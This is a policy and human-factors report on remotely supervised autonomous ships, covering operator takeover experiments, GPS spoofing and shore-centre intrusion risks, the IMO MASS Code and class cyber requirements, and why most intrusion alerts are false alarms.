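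Cryptography can protect a ship's messages on their way to the control centre, but it cannot show that the position they report is correct. If the ship signs each message digitally, the centre can tell when somebody has changed the position on the way. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the message. These protections largely rule out an attacker who can only interfere with the link. A spoofed position, however, enters the ship before the ship signs anything, so a valid signature proves only that the ship reported it. Malware that alters the position before signing also gets a valid signature.

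To check whether the content is true, the operator needs one of the independent sources in the table. A depth reading is often the easiest to get. If the echo sounder shows 15 metres where the chart and tide predict 40, the position, the chart or the sounder is wrong, and the operator should slow the ship while working out which. Over a flat seabed, though, the depth may be much the same at the true and false positions.

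Whether a decision is sensible depends on the facts behind it. Suppose the software has a false position and turns to port to avoid a charted shoal. The turn would be good seamanship if the position were correct, but it could take the ship onto rocks. An operator who reviews only the software's reasoning would approve the turn. In the opposite case, the software has correct data but still steers too close to a dredger. Most experiments on remote supervision involve this second kind of problem.

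### Taking over one ferry or three

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in a simulated control centre. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. Participants supervised a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built to cross a canal in Trondheim. Each participant dealt with two emergencies, one that the automation detected before handing over control and one that the participant had to detect.

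*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same experiment to study why people failed. The ferry stopped by itself to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The operator had either 20 or 60 seconds to press a button and take control. With 20 seconds left, the second boat was about 50 metres away.

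The researchers also varied whether the operator received a warning and whether the operator supervised one ferry or three. The next table gives the share of trials in which the operator took control before a collision.

| | 20 seconds, with warning | 20 seconds, no warning | 60 seconds, with or without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries | 75% | 0% | 100% |

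The time available had the clearest effect (p < 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035). The percentages are rough because each combination of conditions had only about eight trials, from 32 people who each faced two emergencies. With no successes in eight trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 37%. The three-ferry condition also had more traffic (15 boats instead of fewer than ten), so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the extra ferries.

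Three sessions ended in a collision after the operator had taken control, and ten more ended in a collision before the operator did so. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if the ferry was still at least the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres, from each boat. They estimated the probability of a timely and adequate takeover at 69% when the operator had 60 seconds and 20% when the operator had 20 seconds.

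Navigators did no better than gamers at avoiding a boat visible on the screen, which takes quick reactions. They would probably do better at detecting spoofing, because doubting a chart that looks normal takes some idea of what else to compare it with. In the Land's End exercise, senior navigators noticed the false position much sooner than less experienced people. Waiting 30 minutes instead of five before the emergency made participants more bored but had only minor effects on performance. Boredom may matter more on a working shift, which lasts much longer.

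Companies are already increasing the number of ships per operator. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly, a Norwegian company that supervises ships from shore, was approved to supervise one vessel in July 2025 and two per operator that October. It began a three-vessel trial in February 2026. The ferry experiment is only a weak reason for caution about this increase, because an operator supervising ships in open water usually has far more than 20 seconds to respond.

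Slow spoofing can take a ship further off its track between checks when one operator oversees several ships. Suppose a position check, with a camera bearing and a radar range, takes three minutes. An operator who did nothing else could check one ship every three minutes, each of three ships every nine minutes, or each of ten ships every half hour. With a false drift of half a metre per second, a ship could move 90, 270 or 900 metres off its track between checks, respectively. In practice the operator has other work, so the time between checks would be longer.

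*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a live harbour trial in which five participants played a captain responsible for ten ferries and took control of a real research vessel. They received their instructions after an anomaly had been detected on one vessel. The trial could therefore reveal problems with the handover, but not whether a captain would have picked out the right ferry from the ten without help.

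Operators may also have reasons not to intervene. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations*, a Norwegian ferry contract includes penalties of up to 240 million kroner if the operating company misses its automation targets. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos of NTNU ask whether such penalties could influence safety decisions. They plausibly could, especially when an attack is suspected. An operator who takes control because of a slight mismatch between camera and chart will usually find an innocent explanation, and the intervention will look like a mistake.

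### How long it takes to understand the situation

The operator of a large ship has more time to react than the operator of a canal ferry, but the ship also takes longer to stop or turn. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) compares a remote operator taking control with a captain being called to the bridge by a junior officer on an ordinary ship. Until the call, the ship has been running without the captain's involvement, much as an autonomous ship runs without its remote operator's.

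In an online questionnaire, 47 experienced captains said how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide what to do. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. The longest time given for an emergency was ten minutes. Nine captains said five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots travels one and a half nautical miles. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

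In the most stressful cases they remembered, the captains recalled having about eight minutes to act and using about three. They may have remembered themselves as faster than they were. The times also include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator already at the console doesn't have to make.

However, a captain who arrives on the bridge can talk to the officer who called. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective, and 11 rated them as ineffective. A ship without a crew has no officer to explain what happened, so the operator has to depend on the less helpful alarms and messages, at least until a colleague ashore can help.

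None of these times includes how long it takes to realise that something is wrong. A captain gets a call, and half of the ferry emergencies began with a handover from the automation, but a successful spoofing attack may trigger neither a call nor a handover. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes a backup operator, who evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over, from a passive operator, who waits until the system explicitly asks for help. The passive operator has almost no chance of catching a deception that the ship's software has missed.

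### Showing the operator the system's reasoning

One proposed remedy is transparency, which means showing the operator what the software has detected, what it intends to do and why. Navigators now judge collision risk themselves, as van de Merwe notes in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. If software makes that judgement, the person supervising it needs a way to tell whether the judgement was good.

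In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They examined how transparency and the complexity of the situation affected the navigators' awareness, workload and performance. The experiment was the last stage of a larger project described in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Earlier stages included a review of 17 articles, observations and interviews with 11 navigators, and design workshops with five.

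Work on transparency is directly relevant to judging whether a decision is sensible. Suppose the display explains that the ship is turning to starboard because another vessel is crossing from the right and will pass within 300 metres. A navigator can check that against the collision regulations and see whether the software has misunderstood the encounter. But if the ship is relying on a false AIS target, the explanation will be just as clear and the manoeuvre just as correct under the rules. Transparency would help against this attack if the display also showed that the target came from AIS alone and that radar had found nothing there.

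Confidence scores have a similar weakness. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) gave people a collision-avoidance aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. They paired some of its recommendations with a confidence score that reflected how difficult the situation actually was. They could calculate this score because they had designed the test, whereas a spoofed ship's system has to estimate its own confidence, and a strong, steady spoofing signal may raise that estimate.

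### The missing experiment

None of these studies of remote supervision or response times included an adversary. The ferry participants faced a boat on a collision course, van de Merwe and colleagues studied how navigators interpret a system, and the captains recalled events such as traffic, breakdowns and bad weather. The results show how quickly people respond to a problem once it is visible, but provide little evidence on how often a remote operator would notice false data.

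The wider literature is also sparse. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed human-factors research on remote operation from 2013 to 2023. Of the 223 articles that remained after screening, only 15 concerned the maritime sector.

Aviation provides a closer test of deception. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University who each faced three spoofing scenarios in a simulated Cessna 172. The researchers altered the navigation data but left the view outside unchanged, then recorded reaction times, where the pilots looked and signs of biased reasoning. The pilots could therefore compare their instruments with an accurate view from the cockpit. A remote operator might have to choose the right camera first, and might not be able to trust its images.

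The Land's End exercise is arguably the nearest maritime substitute. Its teams worked in and out of fog and got much of their information from screens, as a remote operator would. But each team had five or six people watching one ship. A remote operator watching three ships alone would probably do worse.

MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, has tested a more complex arrangement, in which 12 naval professionals operated a simulated frigate and four uncrewed vessels during unexpected events. This kind of facility could be a good place to test remote operators under attack, since it links people at several control stations. The test would need some runs with false data and some with ordinary faults, without participants knowing which to expect.

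### What people in the industry expect

*Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the industry thinks remote operators should deal with attacks. The researchers, from the University of Plymouth, interviewed 76 people working in 16 countries between April and October 2024, for an average of 54 minutes each. Participants came from insurers, port authorities, navies, technology suppliers and shipping companies, among others. Twelve were deck cadets, and 18 participants had experience in maritime cyber security.

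Participants described the remote operator as the first human line of defence in a cyber incident. They wanted operators to learn to recognise an attack and tell it from an ordinary failure, which they said the industry still finds difficult. But they thought one person would struggle to be both operator and cyber analyst. They preferred to put a security expert in or close to the navigation team, and to teach operators enough security vocabulary to work with that expert.

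Participants most often mentioned making the ship's systems more resilient, with backup instruments, sensor fusion, safe fallback states and better alerts. Company procedures, including one for taking manual control from shore, came second, and training came third. This ranking doesn't show which measure would prevent the most accidents, and participants may have mentioned technical measures more often because they are easier to name.

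Participants named spoofing and jamming of satellite navigation more often than any other threat, but this partly reflects the interview guide, which used GPS spoofing as its example when it asked about threats. Insiders came up less often, which is only weak evidence that they are a smaller danger.

All but one participant expected a cyber incident on an uncrewed or remotely operated vessel to have consequences at least as serious as on a conventional one. The other participant argued that there might be no deaths with nobody on board, and that an electric ship might cause no pollution. This argument is reasonable for a small survey vessel in open water, but much less persuasive for a large ship near a ferry route or a bridge.

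Participants also worried that information known ashore might not reach the master. A security team might conclude that a ship was no longer seaworthy without the master finding out. The master would then be responsible for a ship whose condition other people understood better. To prevent this, the company has to decide in advance who tells the master and who can order the ship to stop.

The study is a good guide to what worries people in the industry, but not to how well operators perform. Palbar Misas and colleagues found participants partly through referrals, and they say including more working remote operators would have broadened the range of opinions. Because few remote operation centres exist, many participants had to predict what a job they had never done would be like.

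### What a shore centre does better

The main advantage of a shore centre is access to other people. If a chart looks odd at night, an operator can keep control of the ship while a security analyst at the next desk examines the network traffic. On most ships, the crew would have to call the IT department, which might not answer. The advantage depends on the company paying for an analyst to work overnight.

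A centre can also replace a tired operator. Participants in the Plymouth interviews pointed to air traffic control, where shift lengths take account of how long people can concentrate. A ship can rotate its watchkeepers too, but it has only a few, and they stay on board for months. A shore company could change operators every two hours if it employed enough people. However, each change adds a handover, where the outgoing operator has to pass on even vague suspicions, such as a sense that a position looked wrong.

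A remote operator's most valuable technical advantage is probably the ability to compare ships across a fleet. Raymaker and colleagues found wide-area spoofing by looking for implausible movements that several vessels shared, and a company could do this with its own ships' data. It could also look for anomalies that affect only one ship. If four ships in the same bay report almost no current and a fifth appears to face a one-knot current, somebody may be spoofing the fifth. A crew on board that ship would see only an unexpected current. The ships must be close enough together to share the same water, so the comparison works better for a coastal ferry company than for a shipowner with ten ships on three oceans.

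A remote operator's tools can be better than those on an older bridge. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes Prometheus, a workstation developed at NTNU with panoramic displays, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. The underlying study found that these features substantially improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental effort. However, a more convincing picture could also make false data more believable, unless the display makes clear which parts come directly from a camera and which the software has drawn.

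### What the operator loses by leaving the ship

People on board can feel the engine slow down and the ship heel in a turn, hear an alarm in the next room, and smell an electrical fire, even if nobody planned to measure these things. A shore operator receives only what the designers chose to measure and the link has the capacity to carry.

Reliable equipment doesn't fully solve the problem of checking a vessel remotely. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes simulator trials in which six participants supervised uncrewed cargo vessels through a display built on top of a complete ship's bridge system. The operators still had perceptual difficulties, although the components were assumed to be reliable. Six people are too few to show how common such difficulties are, but the trials do show that a bridge display ashore doesn't give operators everything they would perceive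 on the bridge.

Designers can restore some of the missing cues. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested touch signals with people who monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles. Touch alone and touch combined with vision both improved awareness over vision alone, without adding to workload. However, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and people deceived by false data may also feel well informed. Whether a touch signal helps against an attack depends on its source. A vibration that represents the ship's measured roll would be independent of a spoofed satellite position, but one that warns of a nearby shoal would be as wrong as the charted position it relies on.

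During a two-second delay, a ship at 15 knots moves about 15 metres, which is trivial a mile from the nearest hazard but could damage the hull at the berth. The bigger problem is that operators get used to delay. If the picture regularly freezes for a few seconds in bad weather, an attacker can freeze it for longer before anybody becomes suspicious.

### One centre, many ships

Somebody who breaks into a remote operations centre may gain access to every ship the centre controls, while breaking into one ship's network usually gives access to only that ship. Participants in the Plymouth interviews gave this as a reason to expect more serious consequences from an attack on a centre, and some thought such an attack could affect a company's whole fleet.

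An intruder in the centre could also deceive the operators while giving orders to the ships. The centre's own computers would sign the commands, so the signatures would be valid, and the operators' screens could keep showing normal voyages. Several of the independent checks would fail at once, because the camera images and depth readings reach the operator through the same computers. A telephone call to a vessel traffic service would still work, and so would a tracker on a separate device if somebody had a reason to look at it.

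The owner can limit the damage by separating the control stations, so that a login for one ship doesn't work for the others. A ship can also refuse commands that would take it outside its operational envelope, although this won't stop an order to steer a plausible course towards a busy port. If the intrusion becomes obvious, the company has to cut off the compromised centre, a step the rules also address, and all of the centre's ships then lose their supervisor at once. A backup centre could take over, but if it uses the same software, staff accounts and connection to the fleet, the intruder may already have access to it.

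## What do the rules require people and systems to be able to do?

The MASS Code describes how a company should cut off a compromised remote operations centre, but no international rule yet requires this. IMO adopted the Code as non-mandatory, and nearly all its provisions are worded as things that owners, crews and systems "should" do. For now, the Code is most useful as a guide to what binding rules will probably contain.

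Under the Code, someone should always be ready to take over from the software, and a human master is responsible for the ship throughout. The ship should also have some means of detecting intrusions, but the Code doesn't specify how well it should work or how anyone should confirm what it finds.

### Which ships, and from when

The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the shore centres that operate them. Most of these ships are at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and make international voyages. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The Code doesn't cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service.

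These limits exclude many vessels that people now supervise from shore. The ferry in the Norwegian takeover experiments carries passengers, most craft that shore centres supervise are small, and navies own many of the rest.

The Code can apply to a single function of a ship. If software avoids collisions on a fully crewed container ship, the Code applies to collision avoidance but not to the work the crew still do. Even then, it applies only if the flag state, the country that registers the ship, considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient.

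The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several governments called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The committee kept the earlier dates but accepted that it may have to revisit them.

Before then, IMO plans an experience-building phase to collect information on how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee ran out of time to design this phase at its May 2026 session, so it left the framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a data repository to its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates of that session as 14 to 18 December, so as of 5 December 2026 the committee had not decided on any of the three.

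If the template records only accidents, IMO will learn little about intrusions that an operator noticed late but in time to avoid harm. The evidence may also arrive too late to influence the binding rules. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) points out that IMO can adopt the mandatory Code before the phase is complete. DNV is a class society, one of the standard-setting bodies that make up IACS.

### What the people in charge should be able to do

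Anyone responsible for running the ship, on board or ashore, should be able to interpret what its systems report, supervise them, verify their decisions where appropriate, and override them. IMO adds that these people need "ample time and sufficient information" before they assume control. The Code doesn't specify how much time is "ample", so a flag state would have to judge this from the concept of operations, the owner's document describing how the ship will run.

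Under a stricter provision, these people are expected to "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the task. The ferry experiment showed that people with only seconds to react often fail to take over in time, so putting a qualified person at the desk isn't enough to meet this standard.

An owner could come closer to it with software that alerts the operator earlier, or with fewer ships per operator. The Code sets no maximum number of ships. Each ship needs its own minimum safe manning document, which lists the staff it must have. A centre with several ships also needs an overall watchkeeping plan that every flag state involved must approve. When a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the original approval.

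The software should also let operators verify the system's behaviour at any time by giving them "timely indicators of task status". These indicators are a good way to reveal many faults. For example, they should show when the engine hasn't responded to an order.

Such an indicator could fail to detect spoofing at all, because it may use the same false position as the chart. The Code doesn't require an independent check here. But the provision refers to the accuracy of the system's output, so a strict flag state could argue that nobody can verify the accuracy of a position without such a check, while a lenient one could accept a display that repeats whatever the receiver reports.

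The same provision includes the phrase "feedback and confirmation where necessary". This probably means that the software should confirm to the operator that a command has worked, though it could also be read as a duty to ask a person about a suspected intrusion. The Code doesn't specify when confirmation is necessary.

It is much clearer about voyage plans. The navigation software should be unable to use or change a plan until the master has checked and approved it. This would stop an intruder who sends the ship a new route, unless the intruder can also forge the master's approval. It wouldn't stop a slow spoofing attack, which doesn't change the plan.

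Operators should also have a simple override that works immediately and is independent of the system it controls. If malware has taken over the navigation software, for example, the override shouldn't have to pass through that software. On board, this could be a switch that returns the rudder to manual control. A remote override ashore may bypass the navigation software, but it still depends on the data link and the centre's computers. An attacker who jams the link therefore also disables the remote override, and the ship has to rely on its fallback state.

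### Where the master has to be

The master may be on the ship or at a remote operations centre, but should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board". The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026), a note from a professional body for mariners, identifies this as one of the Code's provisions of particular interest. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command.

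Taken literally, this rule would complicate the response to a cyber-attack on an uncrewed ship. If the company sends two engineers by helicopter to restore the computers, the master should be on board too, because the ship now has people on it. IMO may not have intended this. Elsewhere, the Code classes people who come aboard for maintenance as third parties, and under the Code, people rescued from the sea by an uncrewed ship should be able to talk to the shore centre. But the rule about the master makes no exception for either group.

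The master should receive the ship's alerts at all times, wherever he or she is. This partly addresses a concern from the Plymouth interviews, that people ashore might know about a security problem when the master does not. It doesn't help when a security analyst suspects a problem but no person or system has raised an alert.

### Detecting a fire and detecting an intruder

The Code treats fires and intrusions quite differently.

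| What the Code asks for | Fire | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Timely detection in every space with a fire risk | Means to detect unauthorised people, physical attacks during the voyage, and "cyber intrusion or interference" |
| Confirmation | Yes, by means independent of the detector | Not mentioned |
| Location | Yes, so that the right extinguisher can be used | Not mentioned |
| If nobody acknowledges the alarm | A second alarm at the control stations and throughout the ship | Nothing specific to intrusions |

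The MASS Code gives no figures for accuracy or response time in either case, but IMO's existing fire rules supply some for fire. They require smoke detectors in corridors and stairways to respond before smoke blocks 12.5% of the light over a metre, to avoid missing fires, but not before it blocks 2%, to avoid false alarms.

The Code sets no comparable standard for intrusion detection. The innovation test described earlier would count as a means of detection, even though it can miss a slow false drift when the current is not known precisely. A door sensor would also count, even if it gave a false alarm every time a wave hit it.

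Part of the explanation is that fire protection is in the part of the Code that gives each goal a set of functional requirements and expected performances, while security is in the part that sets out general principles. Intrusions are also more varied than fires. A camera in the engine room can confirm a fire whatever started it, but no single instrument can confirm all of a stolen password, a false satellite signal and a boarder. Still, a narrower rule seems feasible. IMO could ask for a way to confirm a ship's doubtful satellite position without using satellites, much as it asks for an independent way to confirm a fire.

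The words "or interference" in the provision probably cover spoofing, but this isn't certain, because the provision comes under the heading of access control and a spoofer doesn't need access to anything on the ship. A binding version should cover spoofing explicitly.

The rules on risk assessment partly fill the gap. The owner should consider cyber incidents and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, and should provide independent layers of protection. A false signal that reaches both satellite receivers is one such event. The test plan should also consider how the systems respond to incorrect and unexpected inputs. Under the current text, one flag state could therefore insist on a realistic spoofing test, while another could approve a similar ship without one.

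### What an intrusion alert should contain

IMO's examples of alerts that an autonomous ship should raise include entering a fallback state, losing a backup system, and a power or software failure at the shore centre. None of the examples covers intrusions, but the list is only illustrative, so an owner can add an alert for them.

The general rules for alerts suit faults better than suspected attacks. An alert should help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do. If it is audible, it should also lead them to a display that shows at least the cause. A ship's systems can usually do this for a failed pump, but the position alarm in the sea trial near Bergen couldn't identify malware.

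Each situation should also raise only one alert, if practicable. This could help during spoofing, when a position jump might otherwise set off separate alarms from the chart, AIS and autopilot. But if the software combines these alarms badly, the operator could lose the most useful information, namely which instruments disagree.

Under one rule, an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, which calls for immediate attention. This fits wide-area spoofing well because if two ships in the same bay lose their positions together, their operator should hear an alarm even if each loss alone would have caused only a warning.

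If nobody notices an intrusion at the time, investigators have to rely on records. The ship should keep data on its operations and automated decisions for at least 30 days. Unless the owner keeps the logs for longer, they might contain no trace of an intruder who copied files two months earlier.

### Cutting off a compromised centre

The Code is more specific about a breach at a remote operations centre than about one on the ship. The response goes as follows:

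1. The company has means to detect the breach early.
2. A separate mechanism safely isolates the centre and shuts down its communications and control.
3. The ship either enters a fallback state or accepts control from another location, which may be the ship itself.
4. The centre reconnects only after somebody has checked that it is secure.

The separate mechanism is a sensible requirement, because an intruder who controls the operators' screens may also be able to block an ordinary shutdown command. However, the Code doesn't specify who may trigger the mechanism. If only the centre's staff can trigger it, the intruder may prevent them from doing so or keep them from realising that they need to. If each ship can trigger it alone, a false alarm could stop a ship in a busy traffic lane, and an attacker might fake a breach to stop a whole fleet at once.

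A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship, from that ship's flag state. When a flag state withdraws one certificate, it should review the others it has issued to the same centre. The Code has no provision for warning other flag states, although an intruder in the centre could threaten their ships just as much.

### Extending the ship security code ashore

The owner writes the procedure for a compromised centre into the ship security plan. The International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code requires ships to have this plan, assess their security risks, appoint a security officer and hold drills. IMO adopted the Code in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and made it mandatory from 2004.

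The ISPS Code was written for ships and ports, so IMO uses the MASS Code to extend it to shore centres. The security assessment should look for weaknesses in both the ship and the centre, including human weaknesses. Remote operators who take over duties from the crew should join the security drills, and the ship's security records should include their participation. The centre should keep unauthorised people out.

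The drills may be the most valuable part of this extension. A company could use one to practise responding to a breach of the control room, including telephoning to check whether a ship is where the screen shows it. The ship must comply with the ISPS Code in any case, but the MASS Code is voluntary, so the control room ashore comes under the same regime only if the flag state chooses to apply the MASS Code or has a similar rule of its own. The control room may also be in a different country, where the flag state can't easily send inspectors.

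### Class rules for cyber resilience

IACS sets more concrete requirements in its Unified Requirements E26 and E27, which its members apply to new ships contracted since 1 July 2024. E26 covers the cyber resilience of the whole ship, and E27 covers that of its individual systems and equipment. The MASS Code refers to both in a footnote on connectivity but doesn't repeat their contents.

For detection, E26 requires continuous monitoring of the ship's networks and an alarm if they malfunction or lose capacity. Intrusion detection systems are optional, but any that an owner installs must be passive so that they can't block a genuine steering command. This is a reasonable trade-off on a crewed ship, but it means somebody has to respond to what the system finds.

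E26 also requires local controls that are independent of the main control system, and a way to isolate parts of the network. An affected system should fall back to a "minimal risk condition", such as stopping safely or handing control to another system or a person. Similarly, under E27, equipment outputs should go to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation.

These requirements would help most against malware and unauthorised devices, but would do little against a false satellite signal, which crosses the network as ordinary position messages. Local manual control is of no use on an uncrewed ship until somebody arrives to operate it. Because the requirements apply to new ships, most of the existing fleet doesn't have to meet them.

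### What class societies, governments and seafarers see as missing

IACS considers the absence of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. It argues that without specific requirements for hardware and software, nobody can properly define the tests a system has to pass. Its members, the class societies, earn money by checking ships against such requirements, so they benefit from having more of them. The argument is still convincing for intrusion detection, because a surveyor can't fail a detector that has no standard to meet. IACS is preparing recommendations on risk assessment and communications, and is studying whether shore centres need separate recommendations.

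Some governments had similar concerns in May. IMO records the view that the Code doesn't deal sufficiently with connectivity and the governance of networks. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on the interaction between people and automation. The committee postponed this to the experience-building phase, so the adopted Code has no dedicated provisions on this interaction, even though much of its human oversight depends on it.

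The Code lets a flag state treat a shore centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, which would allow the ordinary watchkeeping rules to apply to remote operators. One delegation objected that nobody yet has enough experience of how such centres perform to decide this, but the committee kept the provision.

The Nautical Institute points out that STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, doesn't automatically govern the roles in a shore centre, though its standards "may be considered" for them. Elsewhere, the Code calls for remote operators to have qualifications at least equal to those STCW requires, plus training in remote operations. But it doesn't specifically call for training in recognising spoofing or a cyber-attack, which participants in the Plymouth interviews wanted. The Cook Islands delegation objected more broadly that the draft gave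 too little weight to the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries.

### Can a ship be autonomous if somebody must always be ready?

Friedman (2026), who studies the law of the sea, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the Code's requirement for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of autonomy. If a person must be able to supervise and intervene, it is questionable whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice. Friedman worked from an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public.

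The contradiction seems weaker in the adopted text than this argument suggests, because software can meet the Code's definition of autonomous while somebody watches it. But the Code does leave little room for planned unattended operation. Under the Code, there should be an effective watch, and somebody should always be prepared to take over. A ship with no crew and no link to shore should normally be in a fallback state, unless its owner has shown that it can continue safely within its operational envelope.

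This matches the direction of the industry. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the class society ABS, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards operations that still involve people on board or ashore.

Friedman also finds it unclear whether computers in a shore centre could control the ship with nobody involved. The adopted Code largely settles this, because it defines a remote operator as a qualified person and calls for a centre to have enough qualified personnel.

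A third criticism, which is harder to answer, is Friedman's point that the Code mostly covers risks to the ship's systems, with little on the risks those systems pose to others. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial waters, as long as they don't threaten its peace, good order or security. An autonomous ship might carry cameras on every side to detect boarders and send the images to a centre in another country. The coastal state could see this as gathering information about its defences.

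The ship's owner could reasonably reply that the law of the sea lists acts "aimed at" collecting information to the prejudice of a state's security, and that cameras watching for pirates have a different aim. But a coastal state can't easily tell what happens to the images afterwards, especially if an intruder has access to the shore centre. The Code doesn't resolve this, so cameras that help protect a ship could also make it less welcome near some coasts.

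### Other rules on the way

IMO has also adopted rules for a more secure alternative to AIS, the VHF data exchange system. It can authenticate messages, which should make false ships easier to reject. The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2028, but DNV notes that carrying the system will remain voluntary. Authentication also can't correct a wrong position sent by a legitimate ship.

A separate Maritime Cyber Code, which will also be non-mandatory, could define intrusion detection more precisely. The Maritime Safety Committee approved a road map for it in May 2026, and a working group is due to meet in 2027.

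## How should a vessel ask a person to confirm a suspected intrusion?

No international rule yet sets out how a vessel should ask a person to confirm a suspected intrusion, so each owner has to design the request. The safest general design is for the vessel to take a minor precaution immediately, such as slowing down, and then ask a person before doing anything disruptive or hard to undo. If nobody answers, the vessel should keep the precaution in place, because an attacker may have blocked the request.

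The main reason for this design is that nearly all alerts from an ordinary detector will be false, and the people who check them will sometimes dismiss a real one.

### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose a ship makes 10-day voyages and its software checks for an intrusion every minute, or 14,400 times per voyage. Even one false alarm per 1,000 checks would mean 14.4 false alarms per voyage. Suppose also that somebody attacks one voyage in 100, and that 95% of attacks raise one alert. In 10,000 voyages, the software would raise 95 real alerts and 144,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,500 would be real.

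The share of alerts that are real is:

ad / (ad + nf)

Here a is the share of voyages that come under attack, d is the share of attacks that raise an alert, n is the number of checks per voyage, and f is the probability that a check raises a false alarm. Because n is so large, f matters far more than d. Raising d to 100% would add only five real alerts in 10,000 voyages. Reducing f to one in a million would cut false alarms from 144,000 to 144, and about 40% of alerts would then be real.

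People who judge a detector by f alone commit the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument about intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and finds that it is still unclear how low a false alarm rate has to be. The data-mining methods popular when Axelsson wrote couldn't get the rate below about one in a thousand.

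The term "false alarm rate" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Axelsson used it for f. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, use it for the share of alerts that are false, which they write is often above 95% for intrusion detection systems. The first detector above has a false alarm rate of 0.1% in Axelsson's sense and 99.9% in the other, so an owner should ask the supplier which meaning applies to a figure in a brochure.

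A ship could get closer to one false alarm in a million checks by asking a person to confirm an intrusion only when two unrelated checks fail together, such as those on radar range and depth. If each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, both will do so in the same minute about once in a million. Requiring both to fail would miss more attacks, though. If each check independently detects 95% of attacks, both will detect the same attack only about 90% of the time. The causes of false alarms are also rarely completely unrelated, since heavy seas can disturb the radar and the echo sounder at once.

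The share of alerts that are real also depends on where the ship is. If ships were attacked on half of all voyages through an area, 97% of the alerts from the one-in-a-million detector would be real, but still only 3% of those from the one-in-a-thousand detector.

### What a person adds, and what gets lost

A person can remove most of the remaining false alerts. Suppose the operator confirms 70% of real alerts and 5% of false ones. With the better detector, the operator would confirm about 67 of the 95 real alerts and seven of the 144 false ones, so 90% of confirmed alerts would be real. But if the vessel acts only on confirmed alerts, it responds to about 67% of attacks instead of 95%, which makes it less safe.

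The 70% and 5% figures are invented, and there seem to be no measured figures for people who supervise ships. Such figures could be measured with the design Sommestad and Hunstad (2013) used in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*. They arranged attacks on five computer networks and compared the detector's output alone with the output of an administrator using the detector. A maritime version would compare a ship's software alone with the same software plus a remote operator.

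These figures would probably change with the number of false alarms. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked two groups to classify simulated network alerts. False alarms made up 50% of one group's alerts and 86% of the other's. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of alerts it called real that were real) was 47% lower. The groups didn't differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

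Precision fell partly because equally careful people make more wrong confirmations when there are more false alerts. The result is mildly reassuring about missed attacks, but 86% is far below the first detector's 99.9%, at which an operator might see a thousand false alerts before the first real one.

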